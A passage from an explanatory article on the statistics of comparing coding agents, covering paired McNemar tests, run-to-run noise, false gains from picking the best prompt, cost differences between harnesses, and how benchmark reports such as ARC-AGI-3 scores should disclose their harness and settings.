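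A significant result from one run can also disappear when a second run is included. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, the best and worst harnesses differed by only 0.2 points in the first run. In the second run, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 3.4 points, which was statistically significant even after correction for testing three pairs. Over both runs, the lead was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

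### Testing a difference on the same tasks

When two agents attempt the same tasks, the evaluator should compare them task by task. Tasks that both pass or both fail don't help to show which is better. Let b be the number of tasks that only agent A passes, c the number that only agent B passes, and n the number of tasks. Then

A's lead = (b − c) / n

flip rate f = (b + c) / n

McNemar's test checks whether b and c differ by more than chance would explain. If the agents were equally good, each task on which they disagree would be like a coin toss. Liu and Han ran Claude Opus 5.5 on 391 tasks in both Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent. Claude Code alone passed 11 of them and mini-SWE-agent alone passed 3, so Claude Code led by 8 tasks, or 2.0 points. In 14 tosses, a fair coin splits 11 to 3 or more unevenly 5.7% of the time, so p = 0.057, just above the usual 5% threshold.

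The standard error of the lead, which measures how much it would typically vary by chance, is roughly

standard error ≈ √(f / n)

The formula works because each task adds 1, 0 or −1 to A's lead in tasks, and only the tasks on which the agents disagree add anything. It is accurate when the lead is small compared with the flip rate. At a flip rate of 13%, it gives these results:

| | 45 tasks | 445 tasks |
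|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 5.4 points | 1.7 points |
| Lead needed for significance (1.96 standard errors) | 10.5 points | 3.4 points |
| True difference detected 80% of the time (2.8 standard errors) | 15 points | 4.8 points |

For the larger set, Liu and Han calculated 5.2 points using the exact test and a flip rate of 14%, so the quick formula is slightly optimistic but close. The formula fails for 45 tasks because a 15-point lead is impossible if only 13% of the outcomes differ. Neither agent can then lead by more than 13 points.

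Under the exact test, if the agents disagree on five tasks and A wins all five, p is 0.0625, which isn't significant. A needs at least six wins out of six, which gives p = 0.031. At a flip rate of 14%, two runs on 45 tasks disagree on six or more only 62% of the time, so the chance of detecting a difference can't exceed 62%. A true difference of 12.9 points would go undetected half the time. A much larger difference would raise the flip rate, and 45 tasks could then be enough.

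Comparing only the two total scores wastes information. If two agents had attempted separate sets of 45 tasks and each passed about half, the standard error of the difference would be 10.5 points, about twice the paired figure. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives a similar example for a 164-question programming test, where two models scoring near 50% would need to differ by 11 points for significance without pairing and by 8 with it. Combining pairing with averaging several answers to each question would reduce this to between 2 and 4 points.

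The formula also applies to published scores. On the SWE-bench leaderboard described earlier, 1.2 points separated the first model from the fourth. Even if only 13% of outcomes differed between those two models, the standard error on 500 tasks would be 1.6 points, more than the gap.

### Small differences in score and large ones in cost

Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models on 50 command-line tasks in three open-source harnesses: Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK. Each agent attempted each task once. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, Goose scored 48% and the other two harnesses each scored 50%. With MiniMax M2.5, Goose scored 38% and the other two each scored 46%.

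The largest gap is 8 points, or only four of the 50 tasks, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0 to 18 points. At a flip rate of 13%, the standard error is 5.1 points, so the gap could easily be chance, but it could also be a real difference that matters to a buyer. Finding out which would require a rerun.

The differences in token use were far larger. For each solved task, OpenCode used about 1.15 million tokens with Qwen and 1.55 million with MiniMax, while Goose used 28,000 and 37,000. OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens with each model, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

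However, the harnesses may not have counted tokens in the same way. Goose took about 18 turns per task with Qwen, so its total is roughly 750 tokens per turn, compared with about 26,000 for OpenCode. A harness resends the system prompt and conversation each turn, and 750 tokens would hardly cover them, so Goose's figure probably leaves out much of what it sent. Vats and Golev took the totals from the harnesses' own records, and they say that differences in token accounting may contribute to the gap.

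Liu and Han priced cached input, new input and output separately, and found smaller differences that depended on the model. With GLM-5.3-Flash on the hard tasks, an attempt in Claude Code cost three to four times as much as one in OpenCode. Claude Code passed 41 of 90 attempts and OpenCode passed 36, so each solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, the harnesses' costs per attempt were within about 3% of one another.

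An agent with a short system prompt can still be expensive to run. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent sent the shortest instructions but used the most tokens of the three, taking 141 steps per task compared with Claude Code's 104. Cost also depends on caching, because model providers charge less for input they have recently processed. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) estimated in *Identical Runs, Different Results* that the same job with the same model cost $0.08 per run in a harness called pi and $1.86 in Claude Code. Most of the gap came from differences in how much of the input the provider served from its cache.

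Differences in cost are often easier to establish than differences in score. When Conn revised a coding agent's instructions, the agent's cost fell significantly, by 58% (p = 0.008). Its score rose by 5.9 points, but that could easily have been chance (p = 0.33).

A token limit can turn a difference in token use into a difference in score. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, all three harnesses passed about 83% of the larger set in their first runs. Liu and Han then recalculated the scores as if every attempt that produced more than about 7,900 tokens of output had failed. Claude Code dropped to 53.5%, OpenCode to 49.2% and mini-SWE-agent to 33.7%. The agents might have used fewer tokens if they had known about a limit, but scores under a tight limit largely measure how much output each harness produces.

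### How picking the best prompt creates a false gain

Random variation distorts results more when an evaluator tries many prompts and keeps the one that scores highest. Suppose someone writes ten equally good prompts for an agent, runs it once with each on the same 50 tasks, and reports the highest score. Suppose also that 13% of the outcomes flip between any two runs.

The difference between two runs has a standard error of 5.1 points. Both runs contribute equally to it, so the standard deviation of a single run's score is smaller by a factor of √2:

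run noise = √(0.13 / (2 × 50)) ≈ 3.6 points

On average, the highest of ten random values from a bell curve is 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The winning prompt will therefore look about 1.54 × 3.6 = 5.5 points better than it is. The false gain grows with the number of prompts and shrinks with the number of tasks:

| Equally good prompts tried | False gain on 50 tasks | False gain on 445 tasks |
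|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 4 | 3.7 points | 1.2 points |
| 10 | 5.5 points | 1.9 points |
| 16 | 6.4 points | 2.1 points |

The calculation assumes that the runs vary independently, that their scores roughly follow a bell curve, and that each prompt works equally well on every task. If some prompts happen to suit these 50 tasks, the winner's score will drop even more on new tasks.

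If some prompts really are better, part of the winner's lead is real. For example, if run-to-run variation and the prompts' true scores each have a standard deviation of 3.6 points, the measured scores have a standard deviation of 5.1. The best of ten prompts would then appear to beat the average prompt by about 7.8 points, and about half of that lead would be real.

Choosing each agent's highest-scoring prompt can distort a comparison even when every agent gets the same number of prompts, because chance inflates the top score more for a less consistent agent. When Liu and Han reran Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, only 4.4% of outcomes on the hard tasks flipped. At that rate, choosing the highest-scoring of ten equally good prompts on 50 tasks would inflate the agent's score by 3.2 points. An agent with a 13% flip rate would gain 5.5 points, a false advantage of 2.3 points.

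Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the effect in Qwen models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions for question answering and text classification. A new version replaced the old one whenever it scored higher on a fixed set of questions. With 16 questions, the final score on that set was 13 to 20 points higher than the accuracy on 600 unseen questions. With 256, it was 1 to 5 points higher. Apparent gains from the established search methods GEPA and MIPROv2 were also too high, by as much as 26 and 7 points respectively, with 16 validation questions.

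Held-out tasks remove this bias, but a small held-out set still gives an imprecise estimate. When Hu and Tang scored the first and last instructions on 64 unseen questions, the estimated gain was right on average, but individual estimates were typically off by about 6 points.

### How many tasks and reruns to buy

An evaluator should begin with the smallest difference that would change a decision. If a buyer would switch products only for an improvement of at least 5 points, there is no reason to pay for a test that can detect 1 point. The next step is to estimate the flip rate from a pilot in which both agents attempt the same tasks. To detect a true difference of d in 80% of comparisons, each agent then needs about

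attempts = 8 × f / d²

At a flip rate of 13%, this gives the following numbers, with runs rounded up:

| True difference | Attempts per agent | Runs on 50 tasks | Runs on 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 104 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 points | 416 | 9 | 1 |
| 3 points | 1,156 | 24 | 3 |
| 2 points | 2,600 | 52 | 6 |
| 1 point | 10,400 | 208 | 21 |

Detecting a difference half as large costs four times as much. At $1 per attempt, comparing two agents costs $832 to detect a 5-point difference and $20,800 to detect a 1-point difference.

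Agents that vary more need more runs. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that, with 500 tasks, it takes 9 runs per agent to detect a difference of 2 points and 36 to detect a difference of 1 point. They used their typical standard deviation of 1.5 points, which corresponds to a flip rate of about 22%.

Reruns are especially important for someone who cares about a single task. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka had six pairings of agent and model each try 52 times to improve a program that predicts flight delays. When they compared two agents on the same model by averaging three runs of each, the worse agent came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Telling the agents apart reliably would have taken dozens of runs of each, and sometimes more than a hundred.

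The runs on 500 tasks in the table are more useful than the runs on 50. Fifty-two runs on 50 tasks can show which agent is better on those 50, but another 50 might favour the other agent. Wang distinguishes between the noise from rerunning a model and the noise from the choice of tasks. Averaging over reruns reduces only the first, while adding new tasks reduces both. If a new task takes the same resources as a rerun, adding the task is therefore more useful.

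Reruns become worthwhile when the benchmark has no more tasks to run, or when the agents are so similar that the choice of tasks hardly matters. Wang gives the example of two models trained from the same starting point, where the noise from the choice of tasks on SWE-bench Verified was only about a sixth of the noise between runs. Two versions of a prompt for the same agent may be similar.

An evaluator who runs each agent several times on each task should average each agent's results on each task, subtract one agent's average from the other's, and calculate the standard error from how much these differences vary between tasks. The evaluator can't treat three runs on 50 tasks as 150 tasks in McNemar's test, because the three attempts at one task are not independent evidence about other tasks.

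Some tasks also provide more information than others. Conn measured how well a single run on each of DeepSWE's 113 tasks tracked the full benchmark score across different models and settings. He scored each run by the share of newly required tests that the agent passed, and only 22 tasks met his standard for a dependable signal. Pass-or-fail scoring would have left 11. A developer who checks small changes to one agent every week could save a lot by using such tasks. Choosing tasks this way is riskier when comparing different agents, because the selected tasks may not represent the work the agents will do.

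The evaluator should fix the number of tasks and runs before looking at any scores. Someone who keeps adding runs until the result is significant will find false differences far more often than the 5% of the time that the test allows.

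## Reporting a comparison and judging a published one

Some people who read a comparison of coding agents will give the winner plain requests, and others will spend weeks tuning it. A single score can't serve both groups, so an evaluator who has the resources should publish two scores for each configuration, one with the shared prompt and one with a tuned prompt, and state the tuning budget next to the tuned score.

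### Two scores and a budget

For two invented agents, the report might contain this table, with both scores from the same held-out tasks:

| Configuration | Shared prompt | Tuned prompt | Tuning budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 64% | 20 proposals, $1,120, 27 hours |
| B | 58% | 67% | 20 proposals, $224, 13 hours |

A is the better choice for someone who won't tune the prompt, and B is better for someone who will. The last column shows that B's lead after tuning doesn't come from a larger budget, since B got the same number of proposals as A at a fifth of the cost.

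The shared score should be compulsory, but the tuned score can be optional because it takes much more work to produce. If nobody tuned a configuration, its entry in the tuned-score column should read "not tuned". Copying the shared score there would suggest that someone had tuned the prompt and gained nothing.

Computer engineers have published pairs of scores like this for decades. SPEC CPU 2017, a suite of programs for testing processors and compilers, has a base score that every published result must include and an optional peak score. For the base score, testers must use the same compiler options for all programs written in the same language. For the peak score, they may choose different options for each program.

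The base rule lets a company choose compiler options that suit its own processor but forbids tuning them separately for each program. The equivalent for coding agents would let each agent have its own prompt but require that prompt to stay the same on every task. This rule makes sense for the tuned score, because a prompt written for a single task could contain hints. SPEC requires testers to disclose their compiler options but not how long they spent finding them, so the budget column would go beyond what SPEC requires.

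MLPerf, a set of benchmarks for machine-learning hardware and software, is closer to a shared-prompt comparison. Entrants in its closed division must use the reference model, so differences in speed come from the hardware and software. The open division allows other models, and MLPerf lists its results separately, which makes it harder to compare an open result with a closed one by mistake.

### ARC-AGI-3 and its two harnesses

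Such a mistake is easy to make with ARC-AGI-3, which tests reasoning rather than coding. Agents play unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions and must work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, describes its two harnesses in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses features designed by the model's developer. For OpenAI's models, it preserves hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations.

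ARC Prize began reporting both scores after a dispute with OpenAI. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% in the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after each action. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued for keeping the reasoning and turning on compaction. ARC Prize replied that it left such settings out of its official scoring to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Both positions are reasonable because the two sides wanted to measure different things.

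In November 2026, the leading models ranked differently under the two harnesses. Zvi Mowshowitz reports the Standard scores in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. The adapter scores are on ARC Prize's *Results* page.

| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |

The *Results* page doesn't name the harness for each score. Fable's 97.7% is probably an adapter score, because it is far above 79% and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* page mentions only these two harnesses.

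To compare the models, a reader should use two scores from the same column. Fable leads by 8.7 points in the Standard harness, and Astra leads by 2.3 points with the adapters. Astra gained 11 points more from its adapter than Fable did from its own.

Comparing Astra's 100% with Fable's 79% would make Astra look 21 points better, but comparing Fable's 97.7% with Astra's 70.3% would make Fable look 27 points better. Both differences mix the effect of the model with that of the harness, so neither shows which model reasons better.

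The adapter scores are also so close to 100% for both models that the test can barely separate them. Fable could have gained at most 21 points from its adapter, less than the 29.7 points Astra gained.

The same mistake can exaggerate progress over time. The *Results* page lists GPT-5.6 at 7.8% and its successor, GPT-6, at 99.95%, a difference of 92 points. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, so the improvement under the same conditions was 55 points.

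### What a report should disclose

Readers can avoid these mistakes only if the evaluator publishes the conditions behind each score. For a comparison of coding agents, that means at least the following:

| Item | What to publish |
|---|---|
| Prompts | The full text of the task prompt, system prompt, tool descriptions and any instruction files |
| Harness | Its name, exact version and any changes to its defaults |
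| Model | The exact version that answered the calls, reasoning effort and generation settings |
| Tools | Everything the agent could use, including internet access |
| Limits | Time, steps, tokens and money per attempt, and how much each agent used |
| Tuning | Who tuned which text, on which tasks, by what method and with what budget |
| Runs | Every run of every configuration, including failed and abandoned ones |

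Several proposals cover parts of this list. Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Benchmarks Are Misaligned with Agentic Software Engineering*, want leaderboards to require the model, the harness version, the dataset version and a hash of the environment. They also want each submission to include at least one test in which something other than the model changes. The Harness Card from *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* has fields for far more detail about the harness, such as how it retries failed tool calls and which actions need human approval. But it has no field for the text of the prompts, so an evaluator could complete the card without disclosing any of them.

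Reasoning effort is easy to overlook because the model's name stays the same at every effort level. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at the maximum, a 45-point difference that a report giving only the model and harness would leave out. With the Provider Adapter, its scores varied much less, from 96.7% to 99.9% across all six effort levels.

The report should also explain how it counts unfinished runs. Wiedmann and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the bare model and a specialist model the agents closed, but scored only the runs in which the agent submitted an answer in time. The agents did about equally well at predicting RNA structures (85%) and classifying DNA sequences (84%), but they finished only 62% of the RNA runs, compared with 89% of the DNA runs. If an unfinished run counted as closing none of the gap, the figures would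 be 53% for RNA and 75% for DNA.

### The argument for disclosing the harness

Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the Harness Card, argue that agents' scores on long tasks aren't valid for comparing models unless the evaluator discloses the harness. Readers may treat the score as a property of the model, as a sign of the field's progress, or as the performance of one complete agent. Zhang and colleagues consider only the last interpretation well defined. Adding benchmarks doesn't help, because each has its own harness and their effects may not average out to zero.

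They support this with results from SWE-bench Pro. In one standard harness, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of one another. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in that harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, a difference of 9.5 points. A reader who didn't know which harness each model had used could easily rank the six wrongly.

This is only one change of harness for one model, and most of the differences Liu and Han measured on their larger set of tasks were smaller. But the case for disclosure doesn't depend on Zhang and colleagues' claim that the harness often matters more than the model. Even if the effect is usually small, readers can't judge whether it was small in a particular comparison without knowing the harness.

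One objection is that separating models from harnesses is artificial because people use them together. Zhang and colleagues agree that a buyer should judge the whole agent, but point out that someone who ranks models is making a claim about one part of it. Another objection is that better models will make the harness unimportant. Zhang and colleagues reply that harnesses have become more complex as models have improved, and that Claude Code's developers redesigned parts of it rather than removing them. This is weak evidence, since developers may keep working on a harness even if it affects the score less than it used to.

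Some people prefer to run every model in one standard harness. Zhang and colleagues accept both this and crossed designs as valid, but note that any standard harness may suit some models better than others. The evaluator would still have to describe the harness.

Zhang and colleagues also expect too much from disclosure. They suggest that a reader with two Harness Cards could tell whether a difference in scores came from the model, the harness or the interaction between them. But if both the model and the harness differ, someone still has to run the missing combinations. This need not be expensive. Their grid of three models and three harnesses cost about $216 for 1,800 attempts, or 12 cents each, with a limit of 50 steps.

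### When the harness is closed and keeps changing

A more practical objection is that evaluators can't always disclose a commercial harness's prompts, because its developer may keep them secret. The developer may also release new versions every few days, so by the time a comparison appears, readers may be unable to get the version that the evaluator tested.

Evaluators can install one version of each agent, turn off automatic updates and record the dates of all runs. They should alternate between the agents rather than test one in June and another in August, so that changes in the models or servers are more likely to affect both. They can also save the first request from each run, as Liu and Han did, remove details that vary between runs, such as dates and folder names, and compare hashes of what remains. If an agent's hash changes partway through the test, its instructions probably changed.

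If the vendor's terms don't allow the evaluator to publish a prompt, the report can give the prompt's hash and its length in tokens. Anyone who records the prompt later can then check whether it is the same. The evaluator can't record changes that happen entirely on the vendor's servers. Rerunning a few of the first tasks at the end may reveal a large change but would probably miss a small one.

The result then describes a product during a particular period. A buyer can use it if the period is recent, but a researcher who wants others to repeat the experiment should choose an open harness.

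### Whether a higher rank means a better agent

Even with full disclosure, a reader has to decide whether the agent in third place is really better than the one in fifth. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, proposes a procedure for comparing any two entries using public results:

1. State which configurations, mix of tasks and method of scoring the comparison is about, and the smallest difference that matters. Huang uses 2 points when there is no better figure.
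2. Check that both agents attempted every kind of task in that mix. If not, the comparison is "unsupported".
3. If there are two ways to judge success, such as human experts and a language model, check that both pick the same winner. If they don't, the comparison is "verifier-sensitive".
4. Calculate the difference and its confidence interval for the chosen mix. If the interval includes zero or the difference is too small to matter, the comparison is "underpowered".
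5. Check whether the chosen mix reverses the published order or changes the gap by clearly more than the margin. If so, the comparison is "target-sensitive".
6. If none of these problems applies, the comparison is "stable".

Judging success differently can change the winner. On AgentRewardBench, a benchmark of web agents, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked first when human experts judged success, but GPT-4o ranked first when GPT-4o-mini, a language model, did.

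Huang also applied the procedure to the top ten submissions on SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark's 500 tasks come unevenly from 12 repositories, so he recalculated the pass rates with each repository counted equally. One submission's pass rate fell from 79.2% to 76.8%, while another's fell only from 78.8% to 78.0%, which moved it ahead of the first. Of the 45 pairs, 39 were underpowered, five were stable and one was target-sensitive. After a correction for making 45 comparisons, none of the differences was statistically significant.

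Part of this uncertainty comes from weighting repositories equally. A repository with few tasks then counts as much as one with many, so a handful of results can move the score. The 95% interval for the first submission's reweighted score is about 14 points wide, roughly twice as wide as for an ordinary pass rate of 79% on 500 tasks. Some pairs might be easier to separate on the benchmark's original mix, but pairs as close as 0.4 points would not be.

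The procedure also includes a calculation of how much the mix of tasks would have to change before the leader lost its lead. An evaluator could do something similar with prompt wordings. In the earlier invented example with five wordings, A led B by 3, −2, 5, 1 and 3 points. If each wording represents a fifth of users, A leads by 2 points on average. If the other four wordings stayed equally common, B would tie with A once 60% of users wrote prompts like the second. A reader who thinks that unlikely can be fairly comfortable choosing A, if A's lead isn't due to chance.

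In Huang's procedure, the label "underpowered" can mean either that there are too few tasks to tell the agents apart or that the difference is too small to matter. More tasks would help only in the first case. The procedure also takes each configuration as given, so it can't show whether the model, harness or prompt caused a difference, as Huang acknowledges. A lead labeled "stable" could therefore disappear if someone tuned the other agent's prompt.

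### Auditing a model announcement

Companies usually announce a new model with a table of scores and put the methods in notes below it. To judge a score, a reader should find out which harness produced it, whether the company added anything to the prompt, and how it tested the rival models. The answers limit what the company can claim:

| What the methodology notes describe | What the scores can show |
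|---|---|
| All models had the same harness, prompt and limits | Which model did better under those conditions |
| Each model ran in its maker's harness with the same task prompt | Which product did better as shipped |
| The company tuned the prompt for its own model only | Whether its tuned configuration beat untuned rivals |
| The company copied rivals' scores from elsewhere | Very little, until the reader has checked the conditions behind those scores |
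| The notes name no harness | Nothing reliable about which model is better |

OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, states that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". That sentence doesn't mention the harness, but ARC Prize's detailed results show that the score came from the Provider Adapter harness at high reasoning effort. The best score with the Standard harness was 62.7%, at maximum effort.

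ARC Prize says the difference between the harnesses is memory, and doesn't mention any extra advice in the prompt. It documents both harnesses in an open-source repository, so a reader can compare the prompts to check.

The *Results* page lists Claude Opus 5 at 30.2%. That entry dates from July, before ARC Prize announced that it would report both harnesses, so it is presumably a Standard score. Comparing it with Astra's 99.9% would give a lead of about 70 points. The lead in the Standard harness was about 32 points, which is still very large.

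The evidence therefore supports the claims that GPT-6 Astra nearly reached the maximum score with OpenAI's memory features and that it scored about twice as high as Opus 5 under the same conditions. It doesn't show how Opus 5 would have done with an adapter for Anthropic's models. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI used the 99.9% score to declare the era of artificial general intelligence (AGI). ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. The Next Web's headline goes too far in the other direction, because the 62.7% score also came from a model in a harness.

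The choice of a rival's score can matter just as much in coding. Gorinova and colleagues list nine Terminal-Bench entries that all use Claude Opus 4.6, with scores ranging from 58.0% in Claude Code to 79.8% in a harness called ForgeCode. A company whose new model passed 70% of the tasks could truthfully report that the model beat Opus 4.6 by 12 points or trailed it by about 10, depending on which entry the company copied. The company would do best to run the rival itself, in the same harness and with the same limits. If it tunes its own model's prompt, it should give the rival an equal tuning budget or also publish its own model's untuned score.

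### How to write the limitation

Most evaluators won't be able to tune a prompt for every agent, and they should admit this in the report. But "prompts were not tuned per configuration" doesn't tell readers which agent the shared prompt may have helped, or whether it could have changed the winner. A more useful version would be:

> All agents received the same task prompt, and we did not tune it for any of them. We drafted it while testing agent A, so any bias probably favours A. A led B by 4 percentage points (95% confidence interval: 1 to 7). B would overtake A if tuning raised B's score by over 4 points more than A's. If the true lead is only 1 point, a difference of just over 1 point would be enough. We did not measure how much tuning would help either agent.

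The evaluator needs a reason for the stated direction. It could be that one agent was used for drafting, that only one agent's system prompt already contained the same advice, or that one agent repeatedly had trouble with an instruction. If there is no such evidence, or if it points both ways, the second sentence could instead read:

> We do not know which agent, if any, this prompt favours.

Readers also need some idea of whether the required difference is realistic. A bias of 2.2 points, which Faisal, Devanbu and Ahmed found, could reverse a lead of 1 or 2 points but not a lead of 4. Their study is only a rough guide because it did not involve agents.

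An evaluator with a little money left can replace part of this guesswork with a test by tuning the prompt for the runner-up alone. Suppose A scored 62% and B 58% with the shared prompt, and B reaches 60% after tuning. A would still be ahead if it were given the same tuning budget, because the evaluator can keep the shared prompt for A if tuning doesn't help. If B reaches 65%, the evaluator has to tune A's prompt too before deciding which tuned agent is better. B's gain is 2 points in the first case and 7 in the second, and both are small enough that the evaluator should check them against the variation between reruns.
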